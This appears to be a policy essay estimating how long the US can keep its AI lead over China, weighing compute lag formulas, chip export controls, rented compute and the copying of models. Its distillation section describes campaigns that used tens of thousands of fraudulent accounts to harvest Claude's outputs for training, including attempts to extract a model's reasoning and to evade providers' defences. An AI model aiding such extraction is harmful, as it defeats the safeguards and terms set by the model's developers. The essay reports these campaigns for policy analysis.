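A reader of the forum version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that its estimate depends on a few wasteful models. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3 probably used a lot of compute to make up for poor algorithms, so later models could match them with much less compute. Without the wasteful models, the reader expected the estimate to fall to about the level of earlier estimates.

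The objection seems right about how fast algorithms improve. But the lag depends on how much less compute a follower needs to match the leader, including any savings from avoiding the leader's waste. Those savings depend on which leader the follower is chasing, and a Chinese developer can't count on OpenAI or Anthropic being as wasteful as xAI was. The 60-fold figure is probably too high for the US–China gap, though something above sixfold is plausible.

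### Kaplan's disclosure

In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, provided unusual evidence about how much compute leading models really need. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the initial stage of training. Lower is better. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology news outlet, reports two further statements by the company:

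- Algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities over the past few years.
- Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and in many cases much less.

For comparison, Our World in Data gives an estimate of 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the highest for any model.

The disclosure covers only "most" models, so the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, could have used more, as a commenter points out in backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, a forum thread. According to the same thread, the figure does include reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success.

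If frontier models need less than 10^26 FLOP, a shortage of chips for the final training run does not explain why Chinese models are behind. The 35,000 B300-equivalents that Pilz and Khan project for DeepSeek could finish a 10^26 FLOP run in about a month at 40% of their rated speed, and ByteDance has ten times as many. Chinese developers must be behind mostly because they don't know how to get a frontier model out of such a run.

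The disclosure also suggests that Ho and colleagues may have underestimated algorithmic progress. Anthropic says outsiders tend to overestimate its training compute. About half of the notable models in the database used by Our World in Data have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading models. If recent models used less compute than researchers thought, better algorithms must account for more of the improvement.

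Seven months earlier, Kaplan's company, Anthropic, had written in a policy paper that most gains in AI capability "have historically come from simply using more" compute. This seems to conflict with Kaplan's view. Both could be true, because the paper covered more than a decade and Kaplan was describing recent years, but policy for 2028 should depend on the recent pattern.

### Compute for experiments

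Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, reinforcement learning and generating training data. Chips therefore still matter to the US lead, but mainly because they help American developers find better algorithms first. The lead from those algorithms lasts only as long as Chinese developers don't learn them too.

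Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that AI developers spend most of their compute budgets on experiments, including two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, which spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. If these two companies could simply copy American methods, they could skip most of that cost.

Some methods also work better at a larger scale, so a follower with less compute gains less from copying them. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with made-up numbers for mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the model processes each word. It might improve efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 FLOP and 4 in a run of 10^25. If the benefit grew evenly between those sizes, each tenfold increase in compute would raise it by about 30%. A 10 to 1 compute advantage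 would then be equivalent to one of 13 to 1, and the follower's lag would be about a month longer. Several such methods together would lengthen it further.

But large ideas have spread quickly in the past. OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, had the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o, according to 机器之心, but scored 142.5 on Anthropic's version of the capability index, compared with 127 for GPT-4o. Almost all of that gain must have come from what OpenAI did after pretraining. Several other developers, including China's DeepSeek, released reasoning models within months, so one of the most valuable algorithmic advances of recent years gave the US a lead of well under a year. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained its model, R1, with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, about a tenth of Epoch's more speculative estimate for o1.

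Epoch AI notes that even a company that understood a rival's method on the day of release would need perhaps three months to copy it, because it would have to do a new training run. With that delay (d = 0.25), the formula gives a lead of just over ten months for a 10 to 1 compute advantage, longer than most estimates of the actual lead.

### How well the formula fits

Chinese models took an average of six and a half months to match American ones on Epoch AI's index. The formula gives a roughly similar lag of 8.7 months with a compute ratio of 10 to 1 and no delay in algorithms. But it can produce almost any plausible lag, depending on the inputs. With Parrack's ratio of 3.5 to 1 between leading developers and no delay in algorithms, it gives only 4.7 months. At that ratio, a lag of six to nine months requires a delay of two to eight months in algorithms.

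The lag alone therefore cannot show whether China is behind because of chips or ideas. The answer matters for policy because there is less left to gain from secrecy if American ideas already take eight months to reach China than if they arrive at once.

DeepSeek is a harder test of the formula because its compute disadvantage is so large. Pilz and Khan's projections give OpenAI about 50 times as much compute as DeepSeek, for which the formula predicts a lag of almost 15 months. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 was only about eight months behind. The formula predicts a lag of eight months when the ratio is about 8 to 1, so DeepSeek seems to be getting about six times as much out of its compute as the formula implies. The comparison is rough, since V4 came out in April and the projections are for the end of the year.

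Epoch AI considers three ways a developer could make up for having a tenth of its rival's compute. It could invent better algorithms, but it has fewer chips for experiments, and American companies can pay more for the best researchers. Copying its rival's ideas is of limited help because American companies can copy its ideas in return, especially if it publishes its models. The most promising method is distillation, which Epoch AI thinks could narrow the gap several-fold but probably not tenfold. A several-fold saving would be about the right size to explain DeepSeek's result, though this doesn't show that distillation was the cause.

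Epoch AI calls the evidence for its conclusion "pretty limited" and doesn't rule out a breakthrough that lets a smaller developer overtake larger ones.

### AI that does AI research

Anthropic's case for a lasting lead depends on a feedback loop in which "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage". As AI models do more of the research, more compute lets a lab run more AI researchers as well as more experiments.

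Research doesn't speed up in proportion to compute, because some steps have to wait for others. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times as much compute might let an American developer do research 1.9 times as fast as a Chinese rival with equally capable models, a speedup close to the square root of the compute advantage.

Such an advantage would grow quickly if the results stayed secret. Suppose that the starting ratio is 3.5 to 1, that compute grows fourfold a year on both sides, and that American algorithms improve sixfold a year. Chinese algorithms, progressing at 1/1.9 of that speed, would improve about 2.6-fold a year. After two years, the ratio of effective compute would be 19 to 1, and China would need another 15 months to reach the level the US had by then. This calculation supports Anthropic's range better than anything in its own paper.

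However, the loop between compute and experiments is not new. If American developers had been researching nearly twice as fast and keeping the results to themselves, their lead should have been growing for years. But in April 2026, Epoch AI found that the gap in capabilities had not changed much over time. This is probably because Chinese developers keep getting the results of American research. The feedback loop can produce a lasting lead only if that changes, or if AI makes research so much faster that the results can't spread in time.

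### Evidence that AI is speeding up research

Estimates of how much AI speeds up its own development vary widely. *My picture of the present in AI*, a forum essay, estimates that AI makes engineers about 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The overall gain is smaller because engineering is only part of research, which also needs compute for experiments, and because part of AI progress comes from larger training runs rather than better algorithms.

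If help from coding models let American developers progress 1.2 times as fast as Chinese ones, a lead of eight months would grow to about 13 months in two years. The true effect would be smaller, because Chinese developers have good coding models of their own.

More recent evidence points to a larger effect. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that the independent evaluator METR found in November that Anthropic was developing its AI systems twice as quickly as last year. OpenAI's pretraining progress has also sped up, and *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes the acceleration in its published loss curve over the past year as "remarkable".

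Neither finding shows that AI is the cause. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once, by about a factor of two, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. AI agents were too weak in 2024 to have helped OpenAI much. Both companies may instead have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic adopted later. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) supports the first half of this account. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models.

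OpenAI's loss curve is also a poor measure of overall progress. According to 机器之心, METR calculated that the company's pretraining loss has been falling about 4 to 10 times as fast since early 2026 as before, but that growth in its models' scores on the capability index has not accelerated nearly as much. The gains in pretraining may take time to show up in finished models, or they may matter less than they used to.

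nostalgebraist's explanation fits the timing well, and a doubling from reinforcement learning would be a single step rather than a loop that keeps getting faster. But it will become less convincing if either company speeds up again without a new training method to explain it. Anthropic's unreleased models will be an early test. Its best internal model in November scored 186.3 on the company's version of the index, almost 7 points above Fable 5.2, its strongest public model.

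Even a strong feedback loop might not lengthen the US lead, measured in months. Suppose AI doubles the speed of algorithmic progress, from sixfold to 36-fold a year, and American ideas still take six months to reach China. With a 10 to 1 compute advantage, the lag falls from 12 months to about ten, although the difference in effective compute rises from 24-fold to 60-fold. The faster algorithms improve, the closer the lag gets to the six months that ideas take to spread.

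## Holding the lead by restricting chips

Each doubling of the US–China compute ratio lengthens the American lead by about 2.6 months if both countries have the same algorithms, or by six months if China has to discover every algorithm itself. These figures provide a rough way to value the four main methods of keeping chips from Chinese developers: limiting legal sales, stopping smugglers, closing foreign data centres to Chinese customers, and keeping chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) out of Chinese factories.

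### What a complete ban could achieve

The best-known calculation comes from IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025). IFP published its assumptions, so anyone can redo the sums. They cover the computing power each country would obtain during 2026, not its total stock. IFP assumed that American companies would produce 6.89 million B300-equivalents and Chinese companies 167,000, and that the US would keep three-quarters of the American chips that did not go to China. With no exports and no smuggling, the ratio is

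(6,890,000 × 0.75) ÷ 167,000 ≈ 31

The other scenarios add chips to China's side. Most of them involve the B30A, a proposed Nvidia chip with half the performance of a B300 at about half the price. IFP calculated each ratio twice, because chipmakers might produce extra chips for China or might have to take them from other customers:

| Scenario for 2026 | Ratio if makers produce extra | Ratio if other customers get fewer |
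| --- | --- | --- |
| No exports, no smuggling | 31 | 31 |
| No exports, but China smuggles 4% of American output | 11.7 | 11.2 |
| China buys 26% of Nvidia's planned output | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| China buys 45% of Nvidia's planned output | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| China buys on that scale from all American chipmakers | 1.6 | 0.9 |

The 26% is China's share of Nvidia's revenue before the 2022 controls. At IFP's price of $22,500 per B30A, the 26% would cost Chinese firms about $51 billion in one year, and the 45% about $88 billion. Alibaba, one of the largest Chinese buyers, plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, according to Chan. The bottom two rows therefore seem out of reach without very large subsidies.

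The top ratio of 31 to 1 also looks too high now, because Huawei is making more chips than IFP expected. Epoch AI's later estimates for 2026 are 23 million H100-equivalents for Nvidia and 880,000 for Huawei. Combined with IFP's other assumptions, these estimates give a ratio of about 21 to 1. If additions stayed at that ratio for long enough, the lag formula would give a lead of 11 or 12 months with equal algorithms, compared with about five months at 4 to 1.

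### Legal sales

In November 2025, President Trump decided against selling the B30A to China, but a month later he agreed to sales of the older H200. The Commerce Department put the H200 decision into effect with a rule in January 2026. Officials now consider applications to export chips up to the level of the H200 case by case, instead of normally refusing them, and a company can sell China at most half as many of any such chip as it sells in the US.

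IFP calculated that the rule could let in up to one million chips, about four times Chinese production. That multiple depends on a low estimate of what Chinese factories make. Epoch AI estimates that a million H200s would add only slightly more computing power than Huawei's output for the year.

IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) estimates that a Chinese developer could use H200s to build a training cluster as powerful as the best American ones at about 50% higher cost. With unlimited H200 sales to China, the ratio of American to Chinese computing power obtained in 2026 would fall to between 1.3 and 4.0. The ratio would be between 2.1 and 6.7 if American developers learned to use 4-bit arithmetic, which Blackwell chips support and H200s do not.

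Very little of this happened. Nvidia's licensed sales to China amounted to at most about 130,000 H200s before it stopped shipping, mainly because Beijing would not approve large imports. Cancelling the licences would therefore deprive China of little computing power today. It also wouldn't affect the H200s reportedly stored in Hong Kong, which have already been exported because US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China. A ban would mostly guard against Beijing approving large imports later.

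Restricting chips would be better insurance as a law than as a Commerce Department rule, which the department can reverse quickly. In January 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill that would let Congress block sales of advanced chips to China much as it can block arms sales. *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* (Scissors and Wong, 2026) argues that Washington can't credibly claim to want to win the AI race while knowingly protecting loopholes for China.

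### Smuggling

Prosecutors are pursuing larger smuggling cases. One accuses Supermicro employees of smuggling $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* reports that John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, told a hearing that this would be the largest export control violation in American history.

The Megaspeed case suggests that the US government has not always wanted to enforce its rules. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 study by Rhodium Group, a research firm that specialises in China, recounts November leaks about the case. The Commerce Department had reportedly paused its investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the department's export control bureau. The department also waited months to put Megaspeed on the Entity List, which names foreign firms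 that need a licence to receive American technology. It added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities on 23 November, after the leaks.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, resigned over his relationship with a Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later, after hearing from senior government officials. According to ChinaTechNews' *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), Huang told Congress that Nvidia had broken no trade laws and that he had not believed the executive was a spy.

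The proposed Chip Security Act would rely less on investigators by requiring exported chips to have some way of verifying their location. One method is to have a trusted server send the chip a challenge that only that chip can answer, and time the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 4 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 400 kilometres. If a chip that should be in Malaysia were in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from a server in Singapore, its reply would take at least 26 milliseconds.

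A smuggler could disconnect the chip, but the missing replies would alert the seller. But the check can't show who is using a chip remotely, and it may not work on chips that smugglers have already moved. It could also discourage Chinese buyers from choosing legal chips. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoors" in the H20, citing American proposals for location tracking.

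The more smuggling there is, the more a crackdown would add to the lead. In IFP's scenarios, ending smuggling raises the ratio from about 11 to 31, which would add almost four months by the lag formula. But IFP assumed that smugglers would bring in more computing power in 2026 than Chinese factories produced. If smugglers bring in as much as Epoch AI estimates they did in 2025, and Huawei makes as many chips as Epoch AI expects, ending smuggling would raise the ratio from about 15 to 21 and add little more than a month.

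### Rented chips

Until the US government issued a rule in November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent chips abroad that it could not legally buy. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this gap to 2009 and 2014, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that its export rules did not cover computing power supplied over a network. In January 2026, the House had voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would also bring such services under export controls.

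*Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to the Nvidia scandal. BIS issued the rule, but its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. The rule took effect on 19 November.

Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any overseas data centre that they know will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the limit is

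12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

At 40% of their rated speed, 760 H100s would take more than ten years to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP. The limit therefore rules out frontier training, but a Chinese company can still rent enough chips for small experiments. A company might try to get around the limit by renting a few hundred chips in each of many data centres. To prevent this, the rule counts data centres as one if they are networked to share resources and balance workloads.

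According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online retailers and social media companies. This exemption could matter more because ByteDance rents large clusters in Southeast Asia, and its TikTok is one of the world's largest recommender systems. The same chips can be used to recommend videos one week and train a language model the next, so BIS would need to know how they are being used.

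The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where Moonshot allegedly trained Kimi K3 on banned chips. American companies are exempt from this requirement if exporters report the shipments. Another part of the rule makes it harder for chip designers in restricted countries to use foreign factories, which is how Huawei obtained its dies from TSMC.

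If Chinese firms lost all the compute they rent abroad, the US lead would grow by just over a month, as the US-to-China compute ratio moved from 8.1 to 1 (Pilz and Khan's estimate by user) towards about 11 to 1 (their estimate by location). The gain would be several times larger if Chinese firms rent anything close to King's upper bound of 9 million H100-equivalents.

### Equipment, servicing and memory

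Unlike controls on finished chips, controls on equipment directly affect Chinese factories, but in 2025 they still let most Chinese buyers get some older immersion lithography machines. These machines, such as ASML's NXT:1980, can make 7-nanometre processors and advanced HBM. IFP wants a ban on exporting any immersion machine to anyone in China, and stricter checks on who buys HBM.

IFP expects such a ban to last because China has no share of the market for these machines, and one analyst it cites doubts that China will gain a meaningful share within ten years. ASML sold its first commercial immersion machine in 2003, and TSMC began 7-nanometre production 15 years later, in 2018. China would probably need less time, since a follower knows which approach works and can hire people who have done it before. In December 2025, Reuters reported that a Chinese laboratory had built a prototype of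 a more advanced machine that uses extreme ultraviolet light, although the prototype had not yet produced working chips.

A ban on new machines would not affect the many that Chinese factories already have. In 2024, several American and allied toolmakers earned well over 40% of their revenue from China because Chinese firms were stockpiling. Restricting servicing is therefore an important part of Anthropic's proposal. Lithography machines need spare parts and regular maintenance by specialists, so a factory that lost both would gradually produce fewer good chips. The Netherlands and Japan would have to cooperate, because their companies make many of the machines.

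Chinese production can grow fast even under the present controls. IFP put the American advantage in HBM production at 3,090 to 1 in 2025 and expected it to fall to 70 to 1 in 2026, because CXMT's output would grow from 40,000 stacks to 2.2 million. The new November 2026 rule does not cover equipment, servicing or HBM.

### How quickly each measure works

A ban on sales does not affect the chips China already has. IFP found that developers have used recent generations of AI chips to train frontier models for about four years on average. In December 2025, 18 of the world's 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still ran mainly on Hopper chips, which Nvidia introduced in 2022. An H200, which came out in 2024, might be useful for frontier training until 2028. IFP expects future chips to be useful for less time because Nvidia now releases a new generation every year.

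An example with invented numbers shows the delay. China starts with 100 units of computing power and would add 150 in the next year and 375 in the year after that. Controls then cut both additions in half:

| | Without new controls | With additions halved | Increase in the US–China ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 100 | 100 | none |
| After one year | 250 | 175 | 1.43 times |
| After two years | 625 | 362 | 1.72 times |

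Halving China's chip supply would eventually double the ratio, with most of the increase coming in the first two years. By the lag formula, the lead would be about 1.4 months longer after one year and two months longer after two. A new limit on sales or smuggling in early 2027 would therefore have most of its effect by the end of 2028.

Remote access is different because the US can take away computing power Chinese firms already use. The November rule gives data centres that already serve Chinese companies 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or face restrictions on future chip purchases. Equipment controls take the longest to work because their effect depends on factories China has yet to build.

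### The case for selling

Huang, whose company Nvidia would earn billions from the looser controls he recommends, called the chip controls a failure in May 2025. Two months later Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, defended sales of the H20, saying he wanted Chinese developers to become addicted to American technology. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, argued that a ban would hand the Chinese market to Huawei. According to Rhodium Group, Huang and his allies believe stricter controls would speed up China's self-reliance and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American computing power.

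Individual Chinese developers do depend on Nvidia. Their software runs on its chips, and DeepSeek could not train its R2 model on Huawei's. But the Chinese government has not let American sales preserve that dependence. After Washington approved the H20, Chinese regulators banned purchases of both the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D, another weakened Nvidia chip. IFP suggested at the time that Beijing might be holding out for a better chip. Washington then offered the H200, which is almost six times as powerful as the H20, and Beijing held up most of those imports too. Sacks himself said in December 2025 that China was rejecting American chips because it wanted independence.

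The claim that controls speed up Chinese chipmaking has some support. The technology policy think tank ITIF (2024) wrote that the controls had "helped spur" China to develop its own industry. Meituan would probably not have trained LongCat on 50,000 Chinese chips if it could have bought Nvidia's best, and a chipmaker learns a lot from a customer like that. Wessner (2026) concludes in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership, and recommends combining narrow restrictions with investment in domestic innovation.

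China's drive for self-sufficiency began before the controls. Its government set up a national fund for the chip industry in 2014, eight years before the first broad controls on AI chips. Emily Harding of CSIS said some policymakers felt misled by the argument that chip sales would hold back Chinese industry, according to EconoTimes' *Emily Harding says US chip exports to China need closer scrutiny* (2026).

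A ban on Nvidia's chips gives Huawei more customers, while restrictions on chipmaking equipment and HBM limit how many chips it can make. As long as Huawei sells everything it can produce, extra demand can't raise its output much in the short run, though it can still raise profits and attract investment. Chip controls are therefore most likely to backfire if China can get the equipment to expand production, which is a reason to be wary of restricting chips while leaving gaps in the equipment controls.

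### What Chinese developers say about shortages

Chinese developers' own statements suggest that the controls hurt them, since developers who were unaffected would probably say so, especially to investors. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been his company's problem and that the ban on advanced chips was. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American developers could devote huge amounts of computing power to research, while serving customers took up most of what his team had.

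These statements are good evidence that chips are scarce, though a developer that is behind has a reason to blame someone else's policy. They don't show how much of the scarcity comes from the controls rather than from limited capital or Beijing's restrictions on H200 imports.

### Lost revenue

Jefferies expects the November rule to cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion, about 10% to 14% of its annual data-centre revenue at the latest quarter's rate. Nvidia would lose that much only if it couldn't sell the chips to someone else.

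IFP considers two assumptions about supply. If Nvidia can make extra chips for China, a ban costs it all the revenue from those chips and gives American developers no more chips. If Nvidia can't make extra, it loses little revenue because it can sell the same chips elsewhere, many of them to American developers. Critics of the controls tend to assume the first case when they discuss revenue, and supporters tend to assume the second when they discuss American supply. The second is probably closer to the truth while chips are as scarce as they are now.

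### Retaliation over rare earths

The argument about retaliation has the best evidence behind it. China refines most of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in the magnets of electric motors and in many weapons, and it has used its control over these and other materials several times:

- In December 2024, a day after the US restricted HBM, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the US.
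- In April 2025, in response to American tariffs, it began to require licences for seven rare earths, and some car factories outside China had to pause production within weeks.
- In October 2025, after the US extended its restrictions on listed companies to their subsidiaries, China announced much wider controls on rare earths.

With the last of these, China made the US put a technology control on hold. In a truce at the end of that month, the US suspended the subsidiary rule for a year, and China suspended its new controls for the same period.

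The April measures were a response to tariffs, so selling China more chips would not guarantee the supply of rare earths. But a stricter chip control still has a downside, because the US might have to give it up in the next negotiation. The November rule came out days before Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. Rhodium Group thinks the fear of retaliation will help keep US policy muddled, somewhere between strict enforcement and open trade.

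### What happens if controls do backfire

Rhodium Group tested two policies against two outcomes for Chinese chipmaking. Under strict enforcement, the US closes remote access, stops smuggling and cancels the H200 licences. Under a "transactional" policy, it lets Chinese firms rent computing power, but only from large American cloud companies. That version of Huang's argument makes more sense than the one for selling chips, because the US could later cut off renters, although it could not take back models they had already trained.

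Rhodium compares the computing power installed in the US with everything that Chinese firms can use:

| | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | 2030, if it grows fast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transactional policy | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

Strict enforcement gives the US a larger advantage in every column. But these comparisons assume that American policy doesn't affect how fast Chinese chipmaking grows, which is what the two sides disagree about. If strict enforcement causes fast growth and the transactional policy would have kept it slow, the ratio in 2030 is 5 to 1 under either policy. Strict enforcement would then give the US a larger advantage in 2027 but not in 2030. That might be worthwhile for someone who expects transformative AI by 2028, as Anthropic does, but not for someone who expects it in the 2030s.

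The gain in 2027 is also modest when measured in months. With equal algorithms, a 12 to 1 compute advantage gives a lead of about nine months, two more than 7 to 1, and even 17 to 1 gives less than 11. Chip controls alone would therefore probably not reach even the 12-month bottom of Anthropic's range. If American ideas also took six months to reach China, 12 to 1 and 17 to 1 would give leads of about 13 and 14 months.

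## Holding the lead by preventing the copying of models

American ideas and skills reach China in several ways. Washington has concentrated on distillation, which American developers blame for much of China's recent progress.

### How distillation works

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. In the original form of distillation, a new model (the student) learns to reproduce all the probabilities of an existing one (the teacher). Training adjusts the student to reduce

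loss = −Σ p(w) × ln q(w)

where p(w) is the teacher's probability for token w, q(w) is the student's, and the sum runs over all tokens. The loss is lowest when the two models agree. If the teacher gives "Canberra" 97% and "Sydney" 2% as the capital of Australia, the student learns the right answer and also the most tempting wrong one.

Customers of closed American models usually see only the finished text, so a Chinese developer has to learn from "Canberra" alone. It can make up for that with more examples, and it can choose questions that teach the skills it wants. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes four uses for the answers:

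- as new training examples
- as step-by-step reasoning for the student to imitate
- to find errors and duplicates in data the developer already has
- as grades for the student's own attempts during reinforcement learning

Grading may be the most valuable of these for a strong student model, because judging an answer is often easier than writing one. Practice with reliable grades might let a student surpass its teacher, which rarely happens through imitation alone.

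Distillation is a common technique. American developers distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and OpenAI sells tools that let customers do the same. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model in violation of that competitor's terms.

Distillation replaces only part of the training process. The student must already be a capable model, and training it to that point takes trillions of tokens of other data and most of the computing power. The teacher's answers also don't show how its developer built it. To make the next model, the Chinese company needs its own methods or a newer American model to copy.

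The imitation step itself needs very little compute. Meituan's LongCat 2.0, which uses 48 billion parameters for each token, took about 10^25 FLOP to train. Training it on another 100 billion tokens of American answers would take

6 × (48 × 10^9) × (100 × 10^9) ≈ 3 × 10^22 FLOP

or 0.3% as much. The 760 or so H100s that a Chinese company can still rent in a foreign data centre without a licence could do that in little more than a day. Anthropic argues that tighter chip controls would also impair distillation, since it requires a minimum of compute. That is true of the training that comes before and after the imitation, but chip controls would hardly affect the imitation itself.

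### What American developers have reported

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, accuses three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which Anthropic does not sell in China. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, estimated that these exchanges contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. If they were all about equally long, the tokens divide as follows:

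| Developer | Exchanges | Estimated tokens | Main targets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 120 to 325 billion | Programming, use of software tools |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 30 to 85 billion | Agent tasks, programming, vision |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1 to 4 billion | Reasoning, grading |

CNAS compares these amounts with the 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples that Epoch AI estimates went into DeepSeek's R1. It says even a third of the total would be orders of magnitude larger. A third would be 8 to 21 times as large, but DeepSeek was responsible for only about 1% of the exchanges, so its own share was probably smaller than R1's set of examples.

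Anthropic says it identified the companies from network addresses and account data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It caught MiniMax before the company released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. These details make the accusation credible, although outsiders can't check the account records and Anthropic competes with all three companies.

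Google reported one campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to extract a model's reasoning, but did not name those responsible. OpenAI has also described Chinese campaigns, which it says adapted to its defences.

The US government took up the accusations on 23 April. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memorandum about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). He blamed mainly groups based in China and said they used tens of thousands of proxy accounts. He also promised that the government would share information with American companies and hold the foreign groups accountable.

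### The case of Kimi K3

On 16 July, Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which scored about as well as American models from four or five months earlier. Six days later, according to the news report *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), Kratsios wrote on X that the company had acquired servers with Nvidia's banned GB300 chips and had used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". He also said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable on a large scale and tried to hide this.

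The charge about chips is plausible. By Cunningham's estimate, the final training run for a model like K3 would take 50,000 GB300s about five days, so even 10,000 could finish it in under a month. But Kratsios said only that training was the likely purpose. It also matters how Moonshot got the chips, because Nvidia could not legally sell GB300s to Chinese companies, but until November US rules did not stop those companies from renting them abroad.

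In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI also accused Moonshot of distillation, saying in their joint advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) that it had extracted "significant" Fable 5 data to train K3. At the end of that month, Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* that OpenAI had accused Moonshot too.

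K3's output also provides indirect evidence of copying. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), fellow Chris McGuire points out that K3 often identifies itself as Claude and that its writing resembles Fable's. The name is weak evidence, because a model can learn it from Claude conversations on the public web. The writing style is better evidence, because Fable had been out for only five weeks and little of its text can have reached the web by then. But if Fable writes like earlier Claude models, K3 could have learned the style from the exchanges that Anthropic reported in February.

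Moonshot denies that K3 is a copy. A day before Kratsios's post, Huang Zhenxin, who runs its enterprise business, told reporters that K3 improved because of original changes to its architecture (李, 2026, *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*). Moonshot says these changes made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as K2, which it had released a year earlier. Algorithmic efficiency usually grows about sixfold a year, so a 2.5-fold gain equals about six months of progress. Even by Moonshot's figure, much of the improvement had to come from other sources, such as more compute and better data.

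*AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that another employee, Randy Xian, replied sarcastically that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July. scaling01 counts 37 days from Fable 5's first launch. Both periods are too short to develop K3 from scratch, but long enough to add Fable's answers in the last stages of training. Xian's reply is therefore a good argument against the claim that K3 is mostly a copy of Fable, but not against the claim that Moonshot used Fable's data.

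A competitor's comment also supports Moonshot. Dean Ball of OpenAI attacked K3 for undermining the returns on frontier models, but conceded that distillation could not explain its performance. Most likely, K3 is Moonshot's own design and learned some of its skills from Claude.

Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, called distillation "IP theft", but several AI experts replied that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. Anthropic wants Congress to clarify that distillation attacks are illegal, which suggests that the law is unclear. CNAS thinks using fraudulent accounts may already be wire fraud.

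### How much China's position depends on copying

The three security agencies give the strongest answer, calling distillation "the core" of the strategy of six Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The Chinese government says the country's AI industry made its progress independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026).

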